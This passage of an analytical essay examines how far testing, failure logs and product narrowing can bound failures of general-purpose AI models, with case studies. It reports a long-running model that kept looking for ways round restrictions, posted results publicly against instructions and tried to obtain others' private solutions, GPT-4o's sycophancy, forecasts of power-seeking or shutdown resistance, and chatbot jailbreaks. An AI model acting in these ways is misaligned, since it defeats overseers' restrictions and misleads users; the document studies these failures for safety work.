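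The precedent therefore supports releasing general-purpose models whose worst failures resemble those of ordinary software, such as a botched spreadsheet, a leaked file or a week without appointments. This is probably a fair comparison for most of what people do with assistants today. But the precedent shows only that society survived unbounded failure at the severity computers then had, so it can't show that the same approach is safe for a model with much more dangerous abilities.

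Even that severity may increase. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. If attackers get models like this, they will need much less skill to exploit existing faults. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to eventually gain more than attackers, as happened with earlier automated testing tools, but warn that the transition may be tumultuous.

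## Whether testing can cover an open-ended range of uses

A developer who doesn't want to rely on repairs after release has to find a model's failures beforehand, mostly by testing. No one can test every possible request, but a sample can be enough to establish an upper limit on the failure rate, just as a pollster can learn a lot about millions of voters from a few thousand typical ones. How hard this is depends on how low the limit has to be and on how closely the test requests resemble what people will really ask.

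### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a system's failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A developer who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure the limit is 1%, and after a million it is three in a million.

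At a billion uses a day, a limit of three failures per million uses still allows 3,000 failures a day. That scale is realistic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. The true number of failures could be far below the limit, or zero, but a million tests without a failure can't show that. To lower the limit to one failure a day at a billion uses a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

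A large company could generate that many answers, but somebody has to judge them. At a minute each, a million answers would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and three billion would take 25,000 years. Developers therefore often use a second model as the judge. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it never detects some kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind occurs.

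The tests also have to be independent. A million rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to a million. The result applies only to the version tested, so strictly speaking the developer has to start the count again after every update.

### A million years of flight tests

Engineers can't test even single-purpose software, such as the software that controls an aircraft, to the standard they want. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, so engineers testing a single copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten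 copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined a cleverer approach, in which engineers fix each bug as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. From this trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would hardly ever fail.

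They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs much more slowly than engineers can test them. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight control, where the software reads its sensors ten or more times a second. It only partly applies to an AI assistant. The developer can run thousands of copies at once, but a billion uses a day means nearly 12,000 inputs a second, so even a very low failure rate per input would produce regular failures.

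Other specialists agree about the limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by this kind of testing. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem with crashes that happen once in hundreds of millions of miles.

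Testing alone won't prove that a general assistant fails less than once in a billion uses. It wouldn't prove this for an autopilot either, and an autopilot's job is narrower, so breadth isn't the reason.

### What breadth adds

The rule of three holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as the uses, so that each kind of request appears in the tests about as often as it does in real life. IDx could arrange this for its retinal software by recruiting adults with diabetes at ordinary clinics, but the developer of a new general-purpose model has no such population to recruit from.

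If the developer did have a random sample of future requests, the rule would cover even uses that nobody had listed. Suppose one request in ten million is about repairing church organs. A million tests will probably include none of these requests, but a billion uses a day will include only about 100. Even if the model got every one wrong, those failures would be well within the limit of 3,000. With such a sample, a developer can therefore cap the failure rate without listing the kinds of use.

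The cap applies only to the average, however, so all 3,000 failures could affect the same group of people. If 3,000 users a day ask about a particular drug for infants, the model could give every one of them a dangerous answer and still stay within the cap.

The average failure rate also changes when the mix of uses does. Suppose a model with a billion uses a day fails on one tax question in 1,000 and on nothing else. If tax questions make up 0.1% of requests, it will fail 1,000 times a day. If they rise to 1%, the same model will fail 10,000 times a day. A developer who tested it on the old mix would have set the limit on daily failures far too low.

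And if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, even a perfect sample of requests won't show how it behaves in use.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Companies have begun to publish studies of real use, which give some idea of how well a developer could imitate that use in testing. In a study of ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues had language models sort about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up about 77% of use, while programming made up only 4.2%.

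Each of these topics is so broad that the list understates how varied chatbot use is. Practical guidance, for example, includes both tutoring and health advice. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models more finely, using a US government list of job tasks. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, its chat service. The ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and the most common, fixing errors in software, for 6%.

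Most of the other tasks are rare. In data from August 2025, Anthropic found that the least common 80% of task categories made up only 12.7% of use on Claude.ai and 10.5% of use among business customers who build Claude into their own products.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how well random tests would cover the rare tasks. If there are 3,000 tasks, the least common 80% are 2,400 tasks that together make up 12.7% of use. A million random tests would include about 53 on each of them, on average. By the rule of three, 53 clean tests show only that the failure rate for that task is below about 6%, a much weaker limit than the three in a million that a million clean tests would give for the overall rate. At a billion uses a day, these rare tasks would together receive 127 million requests.

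The mix of uses is also moving, as these shares of conversations or messages show:

| Service and kind of use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| ChatGPT, seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| ChatGPT, technical help | 12% (July 2024) | 5% (a year later) |
| Claude.ai, coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) |
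| Claude.ai, personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) |

The Claude.ai figures come from Anthropic's report of March 2026, which also found that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% to 19% of conversations in three months. Among business customers, the shares of automated sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled. Some changes are seasonal. Tax requests were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, according to Anthropic's report of June 2026.

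The users change as well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and in more countries. New users may word the same request differently or know less about when to doubt the answer.

Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in an earlier one, so most of the change was in how often known tasks appeared. A developer who had measured the failure rate of each task separately could recalculate the average whenever the mix changed, without new tests. But to show that the failure rate on each of 3,000 tasks is below three in a million, the developer would again need three billion tests without a failure.

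The finding is also weaker than it sounds because the list of job tasks was fixed in advance, and a classifier that has to match each conversation to a listed task will seldom identify a new one. A single task, such as "fixing errors in software", can also cover both a hobbyist's website and the controls of an insulin pump, which a safety engineer is unlikely to treat as the same use.

The studies leave out much of the data a safety engineer would most want to see. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops groups of requests with fewer than 500 conversations or 250 accounts, and its Claude.ai sample excludes conversations flagged as possibly breaking its rules. Chatterji and colleagues exclude banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who give their age as under 18. The published data therefore include fewer rare uses, and fewer harmful ones, than actually occur. Companies can see more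 in their own records, but only after release.

What counts as one "use" is becoming less clear. According to Anthropic, sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out by itself. A typical conversation that produces a blog post in its chat products takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, contains a single human request. An early mistake in such a session can affect every later step. Testing a million separate answers would therefore teach a developer little about how often these sessions fail, a difficulty that comes more from the model's agency than from the breadth of its uses.

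### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Once the model is in use, the company can log its failures by type and estimate how much the log is still missing. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and ecologists use related methods to estimate how many species they have yet to find.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

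N₁ / N,

where *N* is the number of failures in the log and *N*₁ is the number that are the only one of their type. If the log contains 600 failures and 12 are the only one of their type, the chance is 12/600, or 2%.

This works because each logged failure can be compared with the other 599. All but 12 of the 600 share a type with at least one other failure. Those 12 are the only ones of their type, so each would have been a surprise given the rest of the log. If the next failure resembles the logged ones, it should be a surprise about as often, or roughly 12 times in 600.

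This is useful for anyone who thinks failures belong to a limited number of families. A company can estimate roughly what share of failures its log of actual failures misses, which it can't do with a catalogue of risks. If the estimate falls from 20% to 2% over a year, the company has evidence that new kinds of failure are becoming rare.

The estimate gives the share of future failures that will be of types missing from the log, not the number of missing types. The remaining 2% might all come from one fairly common type that the log lacks, or from thousands of very rare ones. The estimate also depends on how failures are labelled. Someone who sorts them all into "wrong answer" and "harmful answer" will have no type that appears only once and will get an estimate of zero, while someone who gives each failure its own label will get 100%.

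The log also has to be a fair sample. People report insulting answers more readily than subtly wrong ones, and they can't report failures they don't notice. The estimate also depends on the mix of uses. A company that starts selling its assistant to hospitals will probably see new types of failure, however low its estimate was the month before.

The estimate also doesn't measure severity. It counts every failure as one, whether the model misspelled a name or helped somebody poison a reservoir. The invented use described earlier has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a £10 billion disaster. A log of 600 failures would almost certainly not include that disaster, and the estimate would be 2% whether or not the disaster was possible. The rule of three also leaves out severity, so a developer who has used it to bound the failure rate at three in a million still doesn't know how much harm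 those failures could do.

### Forecasting rare answers from small samples

A clean test normally shows only that nothing went wrong that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from such a test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The researchers call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*.

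Two requests can both fail in a test even if one succeeds 1 time in 1,000 and the other 1 time in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure these probabilities for a small set of requests and use them to try to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

They first convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as *p* does. If Q(n) is the score that only the top 1/*n* of requests reach, then for large *n* they expect, from the mathematics of extreme values, that

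log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b,

where *a* and *b* are constants. The points therefore lie on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it.

A made-up example shows what this means for the probabilities. Suppose a developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| Number of requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer to any one of them |
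|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tests 1,000 requests once each will probably see nothing dangerous. But among 100,000 requests there will probably be at least one that produces a dangerous response about once in 60 tries, and an attacker who finds it can repeat it until it does.

To check the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, then used small samples of these to predict the worst request in much larger ones. With 900 requests, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of the misuse forecasts. Across all sample sizes and models tested, they were that close 72% of the time.

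For comparison, after 900 clean tests the rule of three would only put the failure rate below one in 300, which allows 300 failures in 90,000 requests. The forecast is much more informative if its assumption about the shape of the curve holds.

It doesn't always hold. Across the settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method's estimate was too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error because it gives the developer false confidence. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores produced underestimates in 72% of cases.

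Most of these tests measured how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate quickly. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled many answers to each request and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would work more than half the time.

They also tried the method on behaviour nobody had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that give an assistant a job and a personality, such as a health adviser, and looked for ones that made the model more likely to seek power or resist being switched off. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently without a list of options.

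The method can't remove the difficulty that breadth causes. Jones and colleagues assume the test requests and the real ones come from the same distribution, though they note that attackers may adapt and users may put models to new uses. They checked forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times as large as the sample. They think the method could extend to billions of requests, but didn't test this. Testers must also name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method helps estimate how often known kinds of failure occur but doesn't help find new kinds.

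### What computability theory rules out

Some writers argue that bounding the behaviour of very advanced AI is mathematically impossible, however good the tests. They start from Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly say, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this by proving *Rice's theorem*, that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can always tell which are which.

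No checker can always determine whether a program will ever delete a user's files. Suppose one could. We could then take any program, block it from deleting files itself, and add a final instruction to delete them. The new program would delete the files only if the original finished, so the checker would reveal whether the original finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can always determine this.

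Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this kind of argument to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They imagine a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, that includes every program a general-purpose computer could run and takes in information that may be as complex as the state of the world. Strictly containing it would require simulating it, which they conclude is infeasible in theory as well as in practice.

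The theorem is correct, but it is too weak to support the argument. It rules out a checker that is right about *every* program. Engineers can still prove things about one particular program, as Klein and colleagues did with the seL4 kernel. They can also build a cautious checker that rejects every program it can't prove harmless, though it will reject many harmless ones too. And they can often limit what a program does without predicting its behavior, for example by running it on a computer with no network connection so that it can't send an email.

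The theorem also applies to ordinary software, including the programs people ran on the IBM PC in 1981, so it doesn't distinguish general-purpose AI from other programs. Virus scanners can't be perfect for the same reason, but people still use them. The theorem applies even to programs with a single purpose, since nobody can write a checker that correctly determines, for every possible payroll program, whether it will ever pay someone twice.

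A language model without tools may be an easier case in theory. It reads a request of limited length, does a fixed amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word), and stops at a maximum length. Somebody with unlimited time could therefore go through every possible request and work out how likely each answer was. In practice there are too many requests to test, as there are too many positions in Go. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible requests that are 1,000 tokens long.

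## Whether past failures were foreseen

Developers can't test every possible request, so before a release they list the failures they expect and test for those. Researchers have published such lists for about a decade, long enough to compare some of them with what happened. The lists should have missed many of the later failures if breadth of use makes failures impossible to list in advance, but they should include most of them, at least in outline, if failures belong to a few recurring families.

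There are four things to check for each later failure:

- whether a list named the kind of failure;
- whether it named the setting, meaning who would use the model and for what;
- whether anyone anticipated the scale or severity;
- whether tests before release caught it.

### Three lists

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that could lead a machine-learning system to cause an accident, by which they meant harm its designers didn't intend. They illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

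| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes, because it earns a reward for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out something valuable, because people can't check its work often enough |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

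They expected such problems to matter more as systems became more autonomous. They wrote that systems which only give people recommendations typically have limited potential to cause harm.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas and marks each as already observed or only anticipated. The team, most of whom worked at DeepMind, classed biased language and false information as observed, and scams, malicious software and excessive trust in chatbots that seem human as anticipated. They left out models that handle images as well as text, risks that depend on a specific application, and abilities they thought were several years away. They also expected to have missed risks that would only become visible with time.

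OpenAI published the third list, the *GPT-4 System Card*, when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The card covers 12 areas, including invented facts, weapons, privacy and overreliance. More than 50 outside experts helped examine the model. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI (2023) says the card covers only some of the risks it foresaw. The card does not cover image abilities or custom fine-tuning.

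Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the five problems from 2016 with real cases. The cases fitted the problem headings, but the causes were mostly in engineering practice and in how people used the systems. For example, they class test drives on public roads as a problem of safe exploration. But before Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, its managers could already review safety drivers' behaviour after the fact to check for inattention, and they rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but took no action, and investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes.

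Their example for scalable oversight is an IBM program meant to advise on cancer treatment at a Texas hospital. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the program from using patient records, so its advice came from official guidelines and journal articles. The project ended without any doctor trusting the program enough to use it on a patient.

Most of these cases began before the 2016 list came out, and the Tesla crash happened a month before it. Raji and Dobbe therefore show that the headings are broad enough to describe real failures, but not that anyone foresaw them.

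### Spam and racist role-play

In June 2020 OpenAI began to let outside developers build products on GPT-3. It had worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI later stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

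OpenAI says that these uses didn't feature as prominently as influence operations in its first risk assessments, but it doesn't claim that nobody had thought of them. It hadn't anticipated some of the misuse, and it had anticipated other misuse but hadn't expected it to be so common.

The published lists are of little help here. The 2016 list covers accidents, so it leaves out deliberate misuse. Weidinger and colleagues include scams, bad medical information and toxic language, which roughly cover both examples. But their list appeared in December 2021, 18 months after people outside OpenAI began using GPT-3.

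OpenAI also guessed wrong about the form misuse would take. Earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

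Existing tests didn't help much either. OpenAI found that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured only one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions, although people were using the model to write. OpenAI had also first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project rather than a product, so it filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it otherwise might have.

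Breadth of use best explains this surprise. GPT-3 was weak by later standards and couldn't act by itself, but writing spam about pills doesn't take a strong model. The company had given many people a tool that would write almost anything, and those people thought of more uses for it than the assessors did.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

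The lists had included this kind of failure, in one case under its present name. A footnote in the GPT-4 card says that sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back a user's preferred answer, can get worse as models grow. The main text also advises companies that build on GPT-4 to consider how changes to its style, tone or perceived personality might affect users.

Amodei and colleagues had described the mechanism in 2016, using the example of a cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would learn from whether a user would be happy with the office after inspecting it for hours. Checking this every time would take too long, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether the user *seems* happy on seeing the office. The robot can then get its reward by hiding the mess.

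OpenAI's update included a similar shortcut, a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The same account explains why nobody stopped the release:

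- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process specifically measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about harm by malicious users.
- OpenAI had research under way on emotional reliance, but hadn't made it part of the release process.
- A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
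- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because of the results from users.

The user trial was a particularly poor check because it measured whether people liked an answer, and flattering answers tend to score well on that measure.

OpenAI was slower to recognise that people would ask its models for deeply personal advice, and hadn't made this use a priority. It called the growth in such requests one of its biggest lessons, and said it hadn't seen as many a year earlier. But Weidinger and colleagues had described this use in 2021, in an example where an anxious user asks a chatbot for therapy or friendship and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) also reports that outside testers had examined the risks of people treating the model as human.

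OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The GPT-4 card had said that overreliance probably increases with a model's capability and reach. The card was right about the direction but did not estimate the size of the effect. Amodei and colleagues' remark about systems that only give recommendations looks less reliable when one system advises that many people.

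Capability explains little of this surprise, since OpenAI fixed the problem by going back to the previous version, which was presumably about as capable. Agency also explains little, since the harm came from what the model told people. Breadth made flattery a safety problem, because people brought their private troubles to the same product they used for spreadsheets. But the immediate cause was that OpenAI changed the training without testing for the most obvious side effect. The maker of a narrow product, such as a language tutor, could make the same mistake.

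### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, and it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post them on a public website, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead, despite restrictions that should have prevented it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it had been given. OpenAI paused access to the model.

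The second case is close to what Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking, which they had warned might get worse with agents that act over longer periods. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI also expressed concern about models that make long-term plans and pursue goals nobody had concretely specified.

The card also came fairly close to the setting. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had connected GPT-4 to software that let it run programs and delegate work to copies of itself, to test whether it could spread and gather resources without help. The group found it ineffective at this. Weidinger and colleagues had excluded abilities that seemed several years away, so their list barely covers either case.

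OpenAI's existing tests missed the failures because the new model was more persistent. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for another way. Each of its steps could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A tester who watched only a short run, or judged one action at a time, could easily have missed both problems.

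The failures came to light before any wider release because OpenAI had limited who could use the model, which is a form of staged release. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did little harm because the post contained a better way to train a small language model, but it would have been worse if the post had contained somebody's medical records.

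OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited internal access.

Agency best explains this surprise. Capability also contributed, since persistence only matters if the model is good enough to find another way. Breadth contributed little, because the failures happened during technical work that OpenAI's staff had given the model, and a narrow research agent with the same persistence could have failed in the same way.

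### Sexualised images of real people

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok often posted the results publicly, in reply to the woman's photograph. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

None of the three lists covers this, because the 2016 list leaves out misuse and the other two exclude images. But this kind of failure was well known. People had used AI to make fake sexual images of real people since at least 2017, and DeepNude, an app sold briefly in 2019, was made only for that purpose. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it filtered graphic sexual material and images of child abuse out of the data for its image models.

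The setting was newer. A DeepNude user had to find the app, make the picture and then share it somewhere, whereas anybody on X could make and share one with a single public reply to a stranger's post. This helps explain why the practice spread so quickly.

The main causes of this case were probably the tool's reach and weak safeguards against a known form of abuse. None of the three properties explains it well. A narrow app had done the same thing seven years earlier, so breadth wasn't necessary, and Grok made the images because people asked for them. Better image editing did make the results more convincing, though.

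### What the lists got right

| Failure | Kind named? | Setting named? | Scale or severity anticipated? | Caught by tests before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-3, 2020–22 | Partly | Mostly not | No, some misuse was more common than expected | No |
| Flattery by GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in 2021 | Only that overreliance grows with reach | No, though some testers were uneasy |
| Long-running model, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Only that longer tasks could make it worse | Not by existing tests, but limited internal use revealed it |
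| Sexualised images from Grok, 2026 | Not in these lists, but well known | No | No | Not known |

People foresaw the kinds of failure fairly well. Their record on the settings where failures would occur is mixed, because Weidinger and colleagues had described someone turning to a chatbot for therapy years before OpenAI treated personal advice as a priority.

The lists did worst on scale, mainly because they contained almost no predictions about it. Weidinger and colleagues used "anticipated" for risks whose likelihood still had to be worked out. A list that doesn't estimate how many people a failure will affect can't be wrong about the number, but it gives a developer no help in deciding which of 21 risks to test for first.

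Naming a failure also didn't ensure that anyone tested for it. Sycophancy had appeared in OpenAI's own documents for two years, but the company's release process still had no test for it. This counts against the claim that developers fail mainly because nobody can imagine what will go wrong. It only modestly supports the view that failures come in a few families, because knowing the family helped little until somebody wrote a test for it.

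### How far to trust the comparison

Four cases are a small sample, and comparing them with the lists in hindsight makes the lists look better than they were. The legal scholar Noam Kolt discusses "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterward. A reader who already knows about GPT-4o can find sycophancy in a story about a cleaning robot. Probably few readers in 2016 would have foreseen, from that story, a chatbot that encourages people's worst impulses.

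A fairer method would be to give the old lists to people who don't know what happened, ask them to write tests, and see whether those tests would have caught the failure. The footnote on sycophancy would probably do well, because a tester can measure how often a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion. "Distributional shift" would do badly, because testers couldn't tell from it which new settings to try.

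The comparison also ignores predictions that haven't come true. The GPT-4 card warns that if several banks rely on the same model for advice about risk, they might make the same mistake together and endanger the financial system. No known crisis has happened this way, though one still could. A list of every imaginable disaster would score perfectly in the table but be useless to a developer with a limited testing budget. OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's answers shows how a developer can spend effort on the wrong version of a real risk.

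The cases aren't a fair sample of failures, either. Three of the four come from OpenAI's accounts of its own models, and the company published those accounts largely because something had surprised it. When tests catch a problem before release, there is usually no incident to write about.

The GPT-4o card describes one such problem. While testing the model's speech, OpenAI found that it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. None of the three lists has an entry for this kind of failure. The company trained the model to use only preset voices and added a program that ends the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the program caught every meaningful change. If developers published more cases of testing finding unlisted failures, the table would probably show tests succeeding more often and the lists less often.

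## Whether a narrow product confines a general model

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep to preset voices, but it could have made imitating the user impossible by keeping the design of ChatGPT's older voice feature. In that design, one program transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read the reply aloud. The program that spoke never received the user's voice, so it couldn't copy it. But the design also kept the user's tone from reaching the language model, and the model couldn't produce laughter or singing.

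A company that builds a narrow product on a general-purpose model can try to confine the model in two ways. *Behavioural narrowing* is meant to keep the model on its task through instructions, fine-tuning or a filter that blocks other subjects. *Structural narrowing* removes the means to leave the task. The company might fix the form of the output, give the product few permissions, or make sure that text from strangers can't trigger an action.

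Instructing a model to stay on topic and restricting what it can output differ most when the model does the wrong thing. If a furniture shop tells its chatbot to discuss only furniture, nothing limits the conversation once the model ignores the instruction. If the chatbot can only pick one of three links to show, it may pick the wrong one, but the customer still gets a link to the shop's website.

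People who want safety shown for each use rely on a narrow product to confine the general model inside it. A safety case for a hospital scribe, for example, depends on the hospital having installed only a scribe, without the model's other capabilities.

### Products that let the whole model through

AI Dungeon, from the American company Latitude, was one of the first products built on GPT-3. The player typed what a character did and the model continued the story. Latitude offered a fantasy game, but players could type anything and the model could write almost anything back. Some people waiting for OpenAI to grant them access to GPT-3 used the game to try the model. In 2021 OpenAI found that some players' stories described the sexual abuse of children, and Latitude added a filter. Players then complained that the filter flagged harmless phrases, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop.

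Company chatbots have had the same trouble. In December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar, and other visitors had it write computer code. A month later the chatbot of the delivery company DPD swore at a customer and wrote a poem about how bad DPD was. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats such episodes mainly as a risk to the company's reputation. That seems right for these two, because neither chatbot could do much except talk, and the dealer's had no way to hand over a car.

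Air Canada's chatbot did more damage while answering a question about the airline's own fares. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied after the trip. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded such applications, as stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer.

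Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, calls this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded the customer $812.02, including $650.88 for the overpaid fare.

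The case is weak evidence about language models, because nobody knows whether the chatbot was one. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may have worked from a script, in which case the script was probably wrong or out of date. But the case still shows a limit of any topic filter. An airline's chatbot is supposed to answer questions about bereavement fares, so even a perfect filter would have let this one through.

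### Telling a model not to act as a medical device

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Most makers of general-purpose models say their models aren't for medical advice, and the FDA doesn't regulate them as devices. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether a model would avoid producing device-like output when told to.

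Under FDA guidance, software that advises clinicians is a medical device if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or if the clinician can't review the basis for its recommendation. Software that gives advice about an emergency is also a device, because the clinician has no time to check the advice.

Weissman and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and that it must therefore never replace or direct a professional's judgement. They then asked for advice on preventive care, followed by a request concerning an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and finally a plea for help designed in advance to get the model to break the rule.

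They did this in five branches of medicine, five times each, which gives 25 answers per model to each request. They also repeated the whole test with a longer prompt, which contained 48 examples of device-like and acceptable advice from the FDA's own guidance. The table shows how often the final answer was device-like:

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
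|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea for help | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The examples made no overall difference in emergencies. On the last request, they helped GPT-4 a little, but Llama-3 broke the rule about twice as often with the examples as without them.

The zeros for Llama-3 also exclude device-like advice that disappeared from the screen. With rules only, it began four of its 25 answers on preventive care with such advice, which was then replaced by an apology that it couldn't help. Presumably a filter removed the advice.

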